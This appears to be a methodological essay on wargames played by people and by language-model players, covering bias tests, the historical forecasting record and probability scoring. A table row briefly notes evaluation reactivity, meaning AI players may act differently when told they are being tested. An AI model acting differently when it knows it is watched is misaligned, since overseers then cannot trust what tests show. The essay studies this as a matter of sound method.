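A sponsor who wants to buy uncrewed boats can get a favourable result without falsifying anything, because AI-only games are cheap enough for staff to try many wordings and keep the one they like. If they try 20 wordings that make no real difference, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one shows a "significant" advantage for the boats at the usual 5 per cent level. This would be an easy way to commit what Matlin calls decision laundering.

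Organisers can make it harder to bias the game by registering the wording and the analysis before the first run and publishing every run, including the discarded ones. They can also label the two fleets A and B and have the analysts write their conclusions before learning which fleet the sponsor wants. If the analysts change their conclusions after they find out, the organisers have found bias.

Designers are harder to check for bias, because nobody can see the scenarios they didn't think of. In Jensen and colleagues' study, two experts wrote all 151 scenarios and checked each other's work. Military officers then reviewed a sample and judged every scenario valid. Their review could have caught an implausible crisis but not a missing one. The researchers acknowledge that their institutional and national perspective may have shaped what they covered. A stronger test is to give the same question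 to a second designer, preferably from another country, who hasn't seen the first game.

Organisers can also test whether Blue's decisions affect the outcome. In the National Security Institute's Taiwan game, the human American team acted aggressively early on, while the AI team was more measured. The institute links both approaches to China's decision to invade. Perhaps neither approach could have deterred a determined China, or perhaps the scenario or the China team made an invasion likely whatever the Americans did. To find out, organisers can script Blue to be as conciliatory as possible in some runs and as tough as possible in others. If every run ends in war, the game's design is probably the cause.

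The human players are a biased sample too. Lamparth and colleagues recruited experts of many nationalities, but acknowledge that the sample leans towards the American view. Who plays can matter a great deal. The West Point cadets, for example, were much harder to mislead than the public. Organisers should have different kinds of people play the same role, such as serving officers and diplomats. If the officers and diplomats differ from each other as much as they do from the AI players, there is no single human standard for judging the AI players.

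In an AI-only game, the organiser chooses the players by choosing the model, and that choice can affect the results. In Drinkall's air war, LLaMA-3.1 made almost four times as many strikes on civilian targets as Gemini-2.5.

Finally, games encourage players to act. People who have given up a day to play want something to happen, and organisers skip the quiet weeks in which a real government would wait. AI players may have a similar tendency. In Lamparth and colleagues' games, the models were less likely to choose passive options, such as leaving the AI weapon off, the longer their simulated discussions went on.

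A good test is to make some runs a false alarm, in which Red's fast boats turn out to be fishing boats that drift off after an hour and Blue has a real option to wait. If the AI captain opens fire in 15 per cent of these runs, then shooting in a similar share of the crisis runs may have little to do with the crisis.

### Biases, tests and remedies

No exercise will have time for every test in this table. Those that could overturn the game's main comparison should come first.

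| Bias | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI players don't decide as people do | Give people the same game, with at least two groups per role | Report the gap, and trust a difference between conditions more if people show it too |
| Too little variety among AI players | Give players extreme characters and follow each one over several moves | Report the spread of choices, and make no claims about types of leader if characters have no effect |
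| Evaluation reactivity | Add a sentence about testing, and a control sentence | Keep only the conclusions that survive both |
| Objective or background text | Run the game with and without the order or framing | Take the wording from published policy and report every version |
| Action menu | Shuffle the options, and compare with free-form moves | Build the menu from moves that players wrote themselves |
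| Deadline | Tell the same story with and without one | Use a deadline only if the real situation has one |
| Choice of model | Use models from several developers | Report each model separately |
| Country names | Swap or mask the names, and give an invented country the same doctrine | Report the named and masked versions side by side |
| Language | Vary the languages of the prompt and the reasoning separately | Have fluent speakers check translations, and report each language |
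| Umpire | Have a second umpire rule on the same moves | Use fixed rules wherever possible |
| Sponsor | Hide which version the sponsor prefers from the analysts | Register the wording and analysis, and publish every run |
| Designer | Commission a second design, and script Blue to both extremes | Report both designs, and rewrite a story that always ends in war |
| Player selection | Have different kinds of people play the same role | Say how the players were recruited, and report groups separately |
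| Pull towards action | Include false alarms | Make waiting a real option, and report how often players use force without a threat |

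## How well past wargames predicted events

A game can pass every test for bias and still produce bad forecasts. The way to check how well games forecast is to compare the results of past games with what happened afterwards. Armed forces have hardly ever done this systematically, so the best evidence comes from university students role-playing pay disputes and takeover bids.

### Real conflicts in disguise

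*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of forecasting the outcomes of six real conflicts, disguised so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Each forecast was a choice from a short list of possible decisions. One group of students used their own judgement. A group of game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, used whatever their expertise suggested. Other students played the parties and argued the conflict out, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast. It took 933 role-players to produce 158 forecasts.

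Across six cases, role-play was right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the students' own judgement 28 per cent. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002), the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong pointed out that one of the cases, a decision about a drug called Panalba, involved no interaction between opposing sides. Without that case, role-play scored 61 per cent and the game theorists scored 28 per cent, no better than guessing.

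Other researchers suggested that game theorists might do better on different kinds of conflict. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore dropped Panalba and added three conflicts of types that game theorists had themselves tried to predict. The table gives the share of correct forecasts for all eight:

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
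|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football players' pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telecoms takeover bid | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steelmaker's investment in new plant | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance over a pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
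| Iraq and Syria's dispute over water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages cover 105 role-play forecasts, 101 by game theorists and 354 by students using their own judgement. The role-play forecasts were more accurate than the game theorists' in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance about once in 250 times if the two methods were equally accurate. The most common role-play result was correct for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer.

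Few people would have predicted this result. Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and professionals how accurate they expected each method to be, and the median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play. More experienced game theorists were no more accurate than newer ones. But Green found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models of the conflicts, so the study tested their judgement rather than game theory itself.

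*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) had already combined the results for five real situations. Role-play was right in 56 per cent of 143 predictions, while experts using no special method were right in 16 per cent of 172 predictions. Green reused three conflicts from Armstrong's earlier research, so the two sets of results probably aren't independent.

Acting out a conflict may help because each side's move depends on the other's last move, and a long chain of reactions is hard to work through in your head. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. Naval postgraduates' forecasts were right 31 per cent of the time and students' 33 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups that acted as the parties scored 60 per cent. This is a reason to let separate AI players react to each other instead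 of asking one model what both sides would do, but only a weak one, because all the participants were human.

A cheaper method, called structured analogies, does nearly as well. Experts list past conflicts that resemble the current one, and an administrator derives a forecast from how those conflicts ended. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) found that these forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for experts using their own judgement. The figure rose to 60 per cent for experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. An organiser should probably try this before paying for a game. To forecast how a government will respond to losing a drone, experts could look at earlier shootdowns. But they would struggle to find analogies for a navy that replaces its destroyers with uncrewed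 boats, and Armstrong warns that analogies are of little use in new situations.

Experts' forecasts were no more accurate when they felt sure of them. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that experts were right in 28 per cent of the 68 forecasts they felt sure about and 41 per cent of the 35 they felt unsure about. Chance could explain that difference.

### From pay disputes to wars

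Applying the 62 per cent to the strait game would be a mistake, because eight conflicts are a small sample, however many people forecast each one. Role-play's score ranged from 29 to 90 per cent across the conflicts. If these were a random sample of such conflicts, the true average could be from about 45 to 79 per cent. Even 45 per cent is well above guessing, so role-play probably has a real advantage, but its size is uncertain.

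The conflicts were also not a random sample. Armstrong warns that researchers studying past events may pick surprising ones, which makes the experts look bad. To check for this, Green compared the four conflicts that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play cut the error rate by nearly half in both groups.

People who knew the outcome also helped to prepare the material, a problem this check can't detect. In six of the eight conflicts, someone wrote the list of possible decisions after the conflict ended. A list that is sure to contain the right answer makes forecasting easier, and nobody has one for an ongoing crisis. The football dispute was fairer in this respect, because Armstrong wrote the description from magazine reports published before the negotiations began.

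Only one of the conflicts was between states. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a new dam on the Euphrates, Iraq was threatening to bomb the dam, and both countries were massing troops on their border. Nine of the ten role-plays correctly ended with Syria releasing more water. This high accuracy may simply reflect a preference for settling among students in a classroom. Players who always made peace would have predicted this outcome every time, but they would have been wrong about any crisis that ended in war.

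The steelmaker's decision is the closest case to a question about adoption. It was a disguised version of British Steel's decision about whether to invest in expensive new technology and, if so, whether to build one plant or two. The managers were competing for resources and status inside the company, as the branches of an armed force do. Role-play was right in 59 per cent of 17 forecasts, while the other methods did about as well as guessing or worse. This suggests that role-play can predict some investment decisions inside an organisation, but it is only one case and doesn't test the series of decisions that adoption requires.

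A navy's decision also involves many more groups than a pay dispute, and role-play seems to lose its advantage when there are many. A vote in Congress on forty uncrewed boats, for example, is more like an American party's convention to nominate a presidential candidate. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University held mock conventions to predict these nominations, with players representing states, interest groups and politicians. They picked 13 of 18 nominees correctly. For the 12 contests that also had opinion polls, the mock conventions and the polls were each right eight times.

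Each role-play used a new group of people, whereas repeated runs with one model don't add new players. Green's and Armstrong's results therefore support using human games to forecast what a few opponents will do next, such as whether a government will retaliate within two weeks of losing a drone. They provide little evidence about doctrine and no direct evidence about AI players.

### The games before 1914 and 1941

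Wargamers often defend the predictive value of games with historical examples. To judge an example, you need to know what the game indicated, what happened later and whether anyone wrote down a prediction beforehand. Accounts often differ even on what the game indicated.

*Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) describes a wargame in April 1914 in which Russian generals played out an invasion of East Prussia with two armies. When lakes separated the armies, the German players held off the northern one with a thin screen of troops, then surrounded and destroyed the southern one. Four months later, the same generals followed what looked like the same plan, and the German army destroyed their southern army in the same way near Tannenberg.

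The historian James Halstead gives a very different account in *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars*. He writes that the game took place in Kiev and began with a German attack on the two Russian armies, one of which came close to defeat. The Russians recovered only after British troops arrived in France, which forced Germany to withdraw three corps from East Prussia. The game ended when both Russian armies were just starting to invade, so nobody played out the disaster at Tannenberg. Its main subject was a campaign against Austria-Hungary, and the general staff held it largely to win over commanders who disliked the war plan.

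If Halstead is right, this famous warning was closer to false reassurance. The game ended with a Russian success against Austria-Hungary around Lemberg, and Russia did take the city that September, but the general staff had designed the game to show that its plan worked. The staff was not trying to make a forecast, and there seems to be no record that it made one.

Halstead also corrects the Ministry of Defence's wargaming handbook, which credits a 1905 game with anticipating the German attack through Belgium. The organisers had written that attack into the scenario, and they wrongly assumed that about seven German corps would enter Belgium several months into a war. British planners held on to similar assumptions for years. Readers of an AI-only game's results can make the same mistake as the handbook if they treat part of the briefing as a discovery.

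The US Naval War College's wargames between the world wars have the best reputation. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet against Japan, later told students there that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", apart from the kamikaze attacks. The Hoover Institution dates the speech to 1960 and describes the quotation as part of a myth that the college's games won the Pacific war.

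There were other surprises. *Professional wargaming* (Curry, 2020) compared the college's 1936 rules with the actual fighting and found several errors. The Americans didn't know until 1943 that one Japanese torpedo could travel as far as a cruiser's guns could shoot, and blamed submarines for the hits. John Curry, who has collected and replayed many old military games, blames poor intelligence for this, not the designers, but a forecast that relies on poor intelligence is still wrong.

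Caffrey writes that the college didn't know the Japanese fleet's real strengths and weaknesses, so the teachers gave it different ones in each game. One year its torpedoes were deadly but its ships sank easily, and another year its ships were tough but its torpedoes were useless. Students had to find out what they were facing before they risked a decisive battle. This was excellent teaching, but it makes the games almost impossible to score as forecasts. A few months into the war, Nimitz sent two officers back to the college to see whether any game had got the Japanese right. They found two games that were close to the latest intelligence and returned with the plans from those years.

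Those two games were useful to Nimitz, but they don't show that the college could predict Japanese strength. With enough different versions, some will be close, and nobody could have known before the war which ones. The games did better on how long an advance across the Pacific would take, where their estimates converged. As the college improved its methods, the expected time grew from days to months and then to years. The war lasted nearly four years, so this looks like a real success, and the estimate was recorded before the war.

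Germany gamed its invasion of the Soviet Union before attacking in 1941, and Caffrey gives figures for this game that are unusually easy to score:

| By early November 1941 | Game | War |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet divisions destroyed | 240 | 248 |
| Soviet divisions remaining | 60 | 220 |

The game was within about 3 per cent on the first number and too low by a factor of almost four on the second. The players had left out the new divisions that the Soviet Union raised once the war began. The game predicted the fighting very well but not what the enemy's institutions would do. This is a worrying precedent for forecasts of adoption.

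In Japan's wargame before the Battle of Midway, the American side sank two Japanese carriers, but Admiral Ugaki overruled the umpires and put the ships back in play. Japan went on to capture Midway in the game. Weeks later, in the actual battle, the Americans sank those two carriers and two more. The umpires' ruling pointed towards this defeat, but the game's official result was a Japanese victory, so anyone who keeps a record of forecasts has to decide beforehand which of the two counts as the prediction.

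### Millennium Challenge and Ukraine

Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge American exercise, is also famous because its organisers overruled the results. A US force faced an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine general who led the enemy side, struck first with missiles and small boats and sank much of the American fleet. The organisers returned the ships to play and restricted what he could do, and the American side won.

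It is hard to say what the first result predicted, although people often cite it as a prophecy. The game warned that if an American fleet sails close to a hostile coast and the enemy strikes first with everything it has, the fleet may suffer terrible losses. The United States invaded Iraq the following year, but that was a different kind of war, against a country with almost no navy. A later war in the Gulf tests the warning only if its conditions hold, so even the 2026 war with Iran doesn't automatically show whether it was right. The first result can't be counted as a correct or incorrect forecast, but it is still valuable as a warning because a planner can check whether the fleet has a defence against that kind of attack.

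Marine Corps University came much closer to a fair test. In the two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it ran a four-day game of the invasion's opening days. Lacey, Barrick and Barrick ran the game and played the two sides. In *The Wargame Before the War* (2022), they compared it with the first five days of the war. The main Russian ground attacks went largely where the players had sent them. The fastest advance was out of Crimea in both the game and the war. The defences north of Kyiv were still holding when the game ended, as they were on the fifth day of the war.

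The air war in the game was very different from the real one. The Russian players aimed all their early strikes at Ukraine's air force and air defences, and had virtually wiped out the air force by the third day, losing 30 to 40 of their own aircraft. In the real war, Ukraine was still flying more than 30 sorties a day. Russia fired about as many missiles in the first 24 hours as the players had, but spread them over many kinds of target.

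This is one of the better results on record, but the scoring was generous. The players judged their own game, and they published their comparison on 2 March, after the invasion had begun. They note that they had "discussed" the two main differences on the ground, but a group that discusses a war for four days will also mention many things that never happen. The scoring of Kharkiv was also generous. In the game, the Ukrainian commander sent three brigades out of the city to counterattack, and a review afterwards concluded that the brigades should have stayed. Lacey and colleagues point out that the real Ukrainian army stayed, as their review had recommended, but this differs from what happened in the game.

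They also expected the Russian army to absorb its early lessons and renew its advance, and added that Russia had been preparing to do so when the game ended. Russia withdrew from around Kyiv about a month later. The game covered only a few days, so the withdrawal is not evidence against it, but the example shows how quickly readers can treat a good short-term result as a longer forecast.

In *Ukraine 2022* (2022), a blog post written three weeks into the invasion, Curry complains that other professional games about the war wrongly had Ukraine falling quickly. His own simple game, designed some weeks before the war, matched its slow pace much better. He had taken the rates of advance from historical tables, made units in cities hard to destroy and given the Russians terrible logistics. History may have been a better guide than the latest intelligence, but Curry admits that he could just have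 been lucky.

### Errors in the rulebooks

The errors are easier to study when the rules have survived. Curry compared declassified tactical games from 1976 to 1984, when NATO was preparing to fight the Soviet Union in Germany. The probability of a kill ranged from 6 to 96 per cent for what was apparently the same tank shot, depending on the rulebook, and from 26 to 83 per cent for the same anti-tank missile. At least one rulebook in each case must have been badly wrong.

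Curry also found no sign of an important Soviet weakness, a shortage of supply trucks, in the surviving professional games or in well-known commercial ones. Until the mid-1970s a Soviet tank division had about 250 supply trucks, compared with 1,500 by 1980. He calculated that a Soviet invasion would have run out of supplies in three days if NATO had put up a fight. His evidence is incomplete, because most of the large Cold War games are still secret or lost, and no war has tested his calculation. Still, the omission is plausible, because designers tend to leave out dull details such as supply trucks.

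A wrong rule doesn't always produce a wrong conclusion. Curry concedes it would be unfair to judge the Naval War College by its rules without looking at the games and reports. He also thinks wargames remain very useful for training people to make decisions, even when they predict badly. He advises designers to pay more attention to military history and less to weapon sales brochures. He gives the example of a sniper who hits the target 95 per cent of the time on a firing range, 9 per cent in a realistic exercise and 1 per cent in battle.

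The same caution applies to the destroyer's automatic mode. If the umpire's rulebook takes the chance of interception from the manufacturer's tests, AI captains will find the mode more attractive than they should. Changing models or running more games will not reveal the mistake.

### Why famous successes don't add up to a hit rate

A hit rate is the number of correct forecasts divided by the total number of forecasts. A list of famous successes includes only some of the correct forecasts and omits the total. Ten striking successes would suggest that wargaming is very accurate if they came from 12 games, but they could easily be luck if they came from 2,000.

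Selective publication can make wargames look more accurate than they are, as Curry's die illustrates. Suppose 20 teams had gamed the invasion of Ukraine, each with an independent one in six chance of getting the invasion's pace about right. The chance that at least one team succeeded would be 97 per cent. That team would probably write an article about it, while the others would have little reason to publish.

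Nobody has counted all the games, and it may no longer be possible. Many Cold War games are secret or lost, and the German army burned most copies of its old deployment plans. Records of the game in which Alfred von Schlieffen tested his plan for attacking France through Belgium survived only by chance, in participants' papers. The surviving cases are the ones that make good stories, including famous failures such as Midway. Caffrey's history includes no game that correctly predicted an uneventful year.

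The predictions also sound more accurate as people retell the stories. Armstrong cites games from the 1960s, apparently the Sigma games of 1964, in which senior American officers found that limited bombing of North Vietnam would fail, as it did. Caffrey read the declassified reports and found that in the second game the American side bombed much harder and sooner than the United States later did, and that both games covered only the first several months of American involvement. The games could not have predicted the outcome of a long war under a different strategy.

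Conditional forecasts are also hard to check against events. American officers ran eight large tabletop games to test plans for Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive, and Ukrainian officials later dismissed the games, saying the war no longer worked that way. Critics of that verdict pointed out that Ukraine didn't follow the plan the games produced, so the counteroffensive's failure doesn't show that the plan would have failed. Successes can be just as ambiguous when a sponsor can carry out its own game's recommendations, as the US Marine Corps did with its redesign.

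Even a complete list of games would need to be compared with forecasts made without games. Halstead remarks that anyone with a map could see the danger of splitting the Russian armies around the lakes. If staff officers would have made the same forecast without a game, the game did not improve it. Green's studies are more informative on this point than the whole historical record, because other people forecast the same conflicts without role-play.

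### Replaying past crises with AI players

AI players seem to offer a way to test wargames' predictions without waiting decades for new wars. Researchers could run a backtest, which means trying a method on past cases whose outcomes are known. They could replay every serious crisis since 1945 a hundred times in a few days and count how often the AI players did what the governments did.

Tests on past crises can overstate a model's forecasting accuracy because its training data includes how those crises ended. Suppose a researcher replays 20 crises. The model recognises 12 and reproduces their outcomes, then gets 30 per cent of the other eight right. It will score about 72 per cent, although its accuracy on crises absent from its training data is only 30 per cent. League and Dawson's AI Napoleon always invaded Russia in 1812, which such a test would have counted as a correct forecast.

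Disguising the crisis helps, but less than it does with people. Green asked participants whether they recognised each conflict and discarded the answers of those who identified it correctly. Nobody correctly identified his three new conflicts. But a model may have been trained on many accounts of the same crisis, and it could fail to name the crisis when asked yet still favour the outcome that appeared most often in those accounts. The most famous crises are also the hardest to disguise. In 2023 Wenyue Hua and colleagues built WarAgent, which had language models replay the outbreak of the First World War with the countries' names hidden, but a murdered archduke and a chain of alliances make the war easy to recognise. Even with a perfect disguise, a few famous wars would be too small a sample for a hit rate.

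Researchers can test whether a model is repeating a past event from its training data by changing a fact that ought to change the decision. In the dispute over the Euphrates, they could state in the briefing that Iraq has no aircraft able to reach the dam. If the AI player for Iraq still threatens to bomb it, the model is probably repeating the real crisis or failing to use the briefing, and either would be a reason to discard the case.

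Using events that the model can't have read about is safer. Researchers would keep a copy of an open-weight model, cut it off from the internet and replay only crises that began after its training data ended. The briefings should contain only documents published before the decision, and somebody who doesn't yet know the outcome should write the list of possible decisions. Otherwise the people who prepare the material can reveal the outcome, as may have happened in Green's studies.

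A test comparing AI players with unaided people needs fewer cases if the AI players are much more accurate. If AI players were right 62 per cent of the time and unaided people 31 per cent, about 15 to 20 unrelated crises would usually be enough to show that the AI players were better. If the AI players were right only 41 per cent of the time, researchers would need about 140. There aren't 140 new military crises between the release of one model and the next, so they would have to include smaller disputes, such as seized ships, ultimatums and threatened sanctions.

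The main studies of AI players haven't tested whether their games predict real events. Payne used invented superpowers, and Rivera and colleagues used eight invented nations, so neither study had a real outcome to predict. Studies by Lamparth and colleagues and by Solopova and colleagues compared models with human players. This can show whether a model plays as people do, but not whether the moves of either predict what governments do.

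Nobody has published a scored record of forecasts from games about military autonomy, whether people or AI models played them. RAND's two games from 2020 are old enough to check, but most of their conclusions have no date or probability attached. Backtesting past cases of adoption would be even harder than backtesting crises, because a model's training data already includes outcomes such as the US Navy's decision to build aircraft carriers. Forecasts about weapons that nobody has adopted yet avoid this problem, but it will take years to find out whether they were right. Organisers who want a record by 2030 would need to start writing down their forecasts now and publish the failures too. Until then, the accuracy of a game about the destroyer's automatic mode is unknown, and the 62 per cent measured on pay disputes and takeover bids can't be used in its place.

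## Turning game results into a probability and scoring it

Suppose that after losing an uncrewed boat, Blue attacks a crewed ship in 70 of 100 runs of the strait game. The defence ministry asks how likely such an attack is next year. The share of runs with an outcome is a probability only inside the game, so the answer for next year may not be 70 per cent.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) can legitimately use a share of runs as a probability because its questions are only about the simulated world. It pauses that world, such as a city in an open-source version of SimCity, and replays it 1,000 times from that moment with different random numbers. If a disaster strikes in 20 replays, its probability is about 2 per cent.

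A forecast about a real navy must also account for the chance that the game's starting event happens. Every run of the strait game starts with the loss of the boat, which may never happen. If that loss had a 5 per cent chance of happening next year, the attack would be only 3.5 per cent likely, even if the game's 70 per cent were exactly right.

The designer also decides how many games to run under each set of conditions. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games, but this averages 17 per cent in games without a deadline and 100 per cent in games with one. If three-quarters of the games had been played without a deadline, the average would have been about 38 per cent.

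### How far 20 out of 21 can be trusted

The share of runs with a given outcome is an uncertain estimate even of how often the game itself produces that outcome. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of Payne's 21 games, or 95 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 76 to 99.9 per cent. If the true rate were 76 per cent, there would be nuclear use in 20 or more of 21 games only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 99.9 per cent, there would be nuclear use in 20 or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time.

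The interval covers more games between the same three models, under the same rules and with the same mix of scenarios, but not newer models, other rules or real governments. League and Dawson's crisis game, for example, ended without war in both of its first two versions.

More runs would narrow the interval, which makes thousands of cheap AI runs look persuasive. But runs of one model share that model's errors. If it exaggerates how much a government minds losing a boat, it probably does so in all 100 runs. If *r* is the correlation between runs, from 0 for unrelated runs to 1 for identical ones, then *n* runs carry as much information as this many independent ones:

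effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between runs, *r*, is 0.3, 100 runs give as much information as 100 / 30.7, or about 3, independent runs. Ten thousand runs are also equivalent to about 3, because the equivalent number of independent runs can never exceed 1/*r*. At that correlation, Payne's 21 games would count as 3, and even if all 3 went nuclear, that would be compatible with any rate of nuclear use above roughly 30 per cent.

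The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, and the true figure could well be higher. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven models to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, ten times for each answer. On the main set of questions, the correlations between repeated judgements were 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A model has more room to vary in a long game than in marking an answer, so these figures may not apply to wargames.

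Someone who only wants to know how often this model attacks with this briefing can count all 100 runs without the correction. Any wider claim needs the correction, because the runs cover only one model and one briefing.

Adding other models helps only to a limited extent, because models tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same one of its three wrong answers about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found correlations of about 0.64 to 0.83 between their errors. By the formula above, 15 such models provide about as much information as 1.2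 to 1.5 independent ones. A second group of human players would probably add more information than another thousand runs would.

### Starting from a base rate

A forecaster should start with the base rate, which is the share of comparable past cases in which the event occurred, and then adjust it using the game's results. For example, if governments attacked a crewed target after 4 of 20 past incidents in which they lost a drone (invented figures), the base rate would be 20 per cent.

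Suppose a forecasting method is right 62 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, whether the true answer is yes or no. Out of 100 such incidents, 20 would lead to an attack and 80 wouldn't. The method would correctly predict an attack in about 12 of the 20 and wrongly predict one in about 30 of the 80. So only about 29 per cent of its attack predictions would be right.

The usual shortcut uses a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the method says yes when the true answer is yes than when it is no:

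- likelihood ratio = 0.62 / 0.38 = 1.6
- odds before the game = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds after the game = 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.41 (using the unrounded ratio)
- probability after the game = 0.41 / 1.41 = 29 per cent

If the method predicts no attack, the forecast falls to 13 per cent.

The 62 per cent accuracy figure is only an illustration. It comes from the student role-play in Green's *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004), not from an AI-only game or from forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

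At this base rate, a forecaster who always said no would be right 80 per cent of the time, more often than the method is. The method is still more useful because its answer changes with the case.

If three independent games all predicted an attack, the forecast would rise to 52 per cent. A forecaster who multiplied the odds by 1.6 for each of 100 runs of one model would become practically certain of an attack, even though those runs might provide only as much evidence as three independent games.

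### What to write down before play

The forecaster should make most of the decisions before seeing any results.

1. **Fix the question and the date.** The earlier question about retaliation for a lost drone does both.
2. **Record the base rate and the cases behind it.** Four attacks in 20 incidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent, so the choice of cases can matter more than the game. If there are no comparable cases, tournaments offer a crude fallback. In a spring 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, 67 per cent of yes-or-no questions resolved as no, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. But people choose tournament questions partly because the answers are in doubt, so a one in three chance is probably too generous for a change in naval doctrine.
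3. **Write down which results would move the forecast, and how far.** The table below is an example.
4. **Run the game and publish the probability,** even if the game didn't change it.
5. **Score the forecast** when the question resolves.

In this example, naval officers and AI players play the same game, and "usually" means in at least two-thirds of runs.

| Result of the game | Likelihood ratio | Forecast |
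|---|---|---|
| Officers and AI players both usually attack a crewed target | 1.6 | 29% |
| Anything else, including a result that changes with the wording | 1 | 20% |
| Officers and AI players both usually hold back | 0.6 | 13% |

These ratios are guesses, because no game about military autonomy has a track record from which to calculate them, and they should stay close to 1 until one does. For a game with only AI players, a ratio of 1.2 might be generous, and it would raise a forecast of 20 per cent to only 23 per cent.

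A simple way to check such a plan is to average the possible forecasts, weighting each by how likely the forecaster thinks that result is. The average must equal the base rate. In the 62 per cent example, the method gives a yes 43 per cent of the time and a no 57 per cent of the time, and 0.43 × 29 + 0.57 × 13 is about 20, the base rate. If every possible result would raise the forecast, the forecaster should have raised it before the game. A sponsor who can't name a result that would lower the forecast wants to use the game for promotion rather than forecasting.

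### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The score for several questions is the average of their individual scores. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that this score is standard in research on forecasting with language models.

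Here are the scores of four forecasts of the attack. The last column gives each forecast's average score over many such questions if the true probability is 29 per cent.

| Forecast | Score if there is no attack | Score if there is an attack | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (base rate) | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.214 |
| 29% (adjusted for the game) | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.206 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
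| 70% (share of runs) | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.374 |

Forecasters get the best average score by reporting the true probability, so they gain nothing by exaggerating. Using the share of game runs in which an event occurs as its forecast probability scores much worse than forecasting 50 per cent.

A single question can't show which method is better. If there is no attack, the base rate scores better than the adjusted forecast, although the adjusted forecast was closer to the true probability. Even over many questions the difference is small. With a base rate of 20 per cent, a method that really was right 62 per cent of the time would improve the average score only from 0.160 to 0.154. The organisers would need nearly 900 unrelated questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Anyone who wants a track record should therefore attach many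 small forecasts about deadlines, budget lines, software settings and the like to each game, as well as the one that interests the minister.

### Cheaper ways to get a forecast

A game's forecasts should also be compared with those from much cheaper methods, such as asking officials, though officials' unaided judgement is a weak benchmark. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) uses more than 60,000 probability judgements from nearly 2,000 national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and most of them would have done better by answering 50 per cent to everything.

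These were quick survey answers, mostly about current facts, and a panel that works on a question for a week should do better. Training also helped. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't.

Friedman asked some officials how likely a claim was and others how likely its opposite was, and the average answers added up to 110 per cent. People seem to find it easier to imagine why a claim is true than why it is false. A vivid game about captains handing over control could strengthen this bias, so organisers should ask half the panel how likely the navy is to adopt the automatic mode and the other half how likely it is not to.

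Subject expertise doesn't guarantee more accurate forecasts either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared subject experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have a much longer record. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts and found market probabilities highly calibrated, meaning events priced at 30 per cent happened about 30 per cent of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the study also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas. A market also needs enough bettors, which is a problem for a question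 about one navy's doctrine.

The competing method that has improved most is asking a language model directly for a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. These scores can't be compared with Friedman's because the questions were different. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

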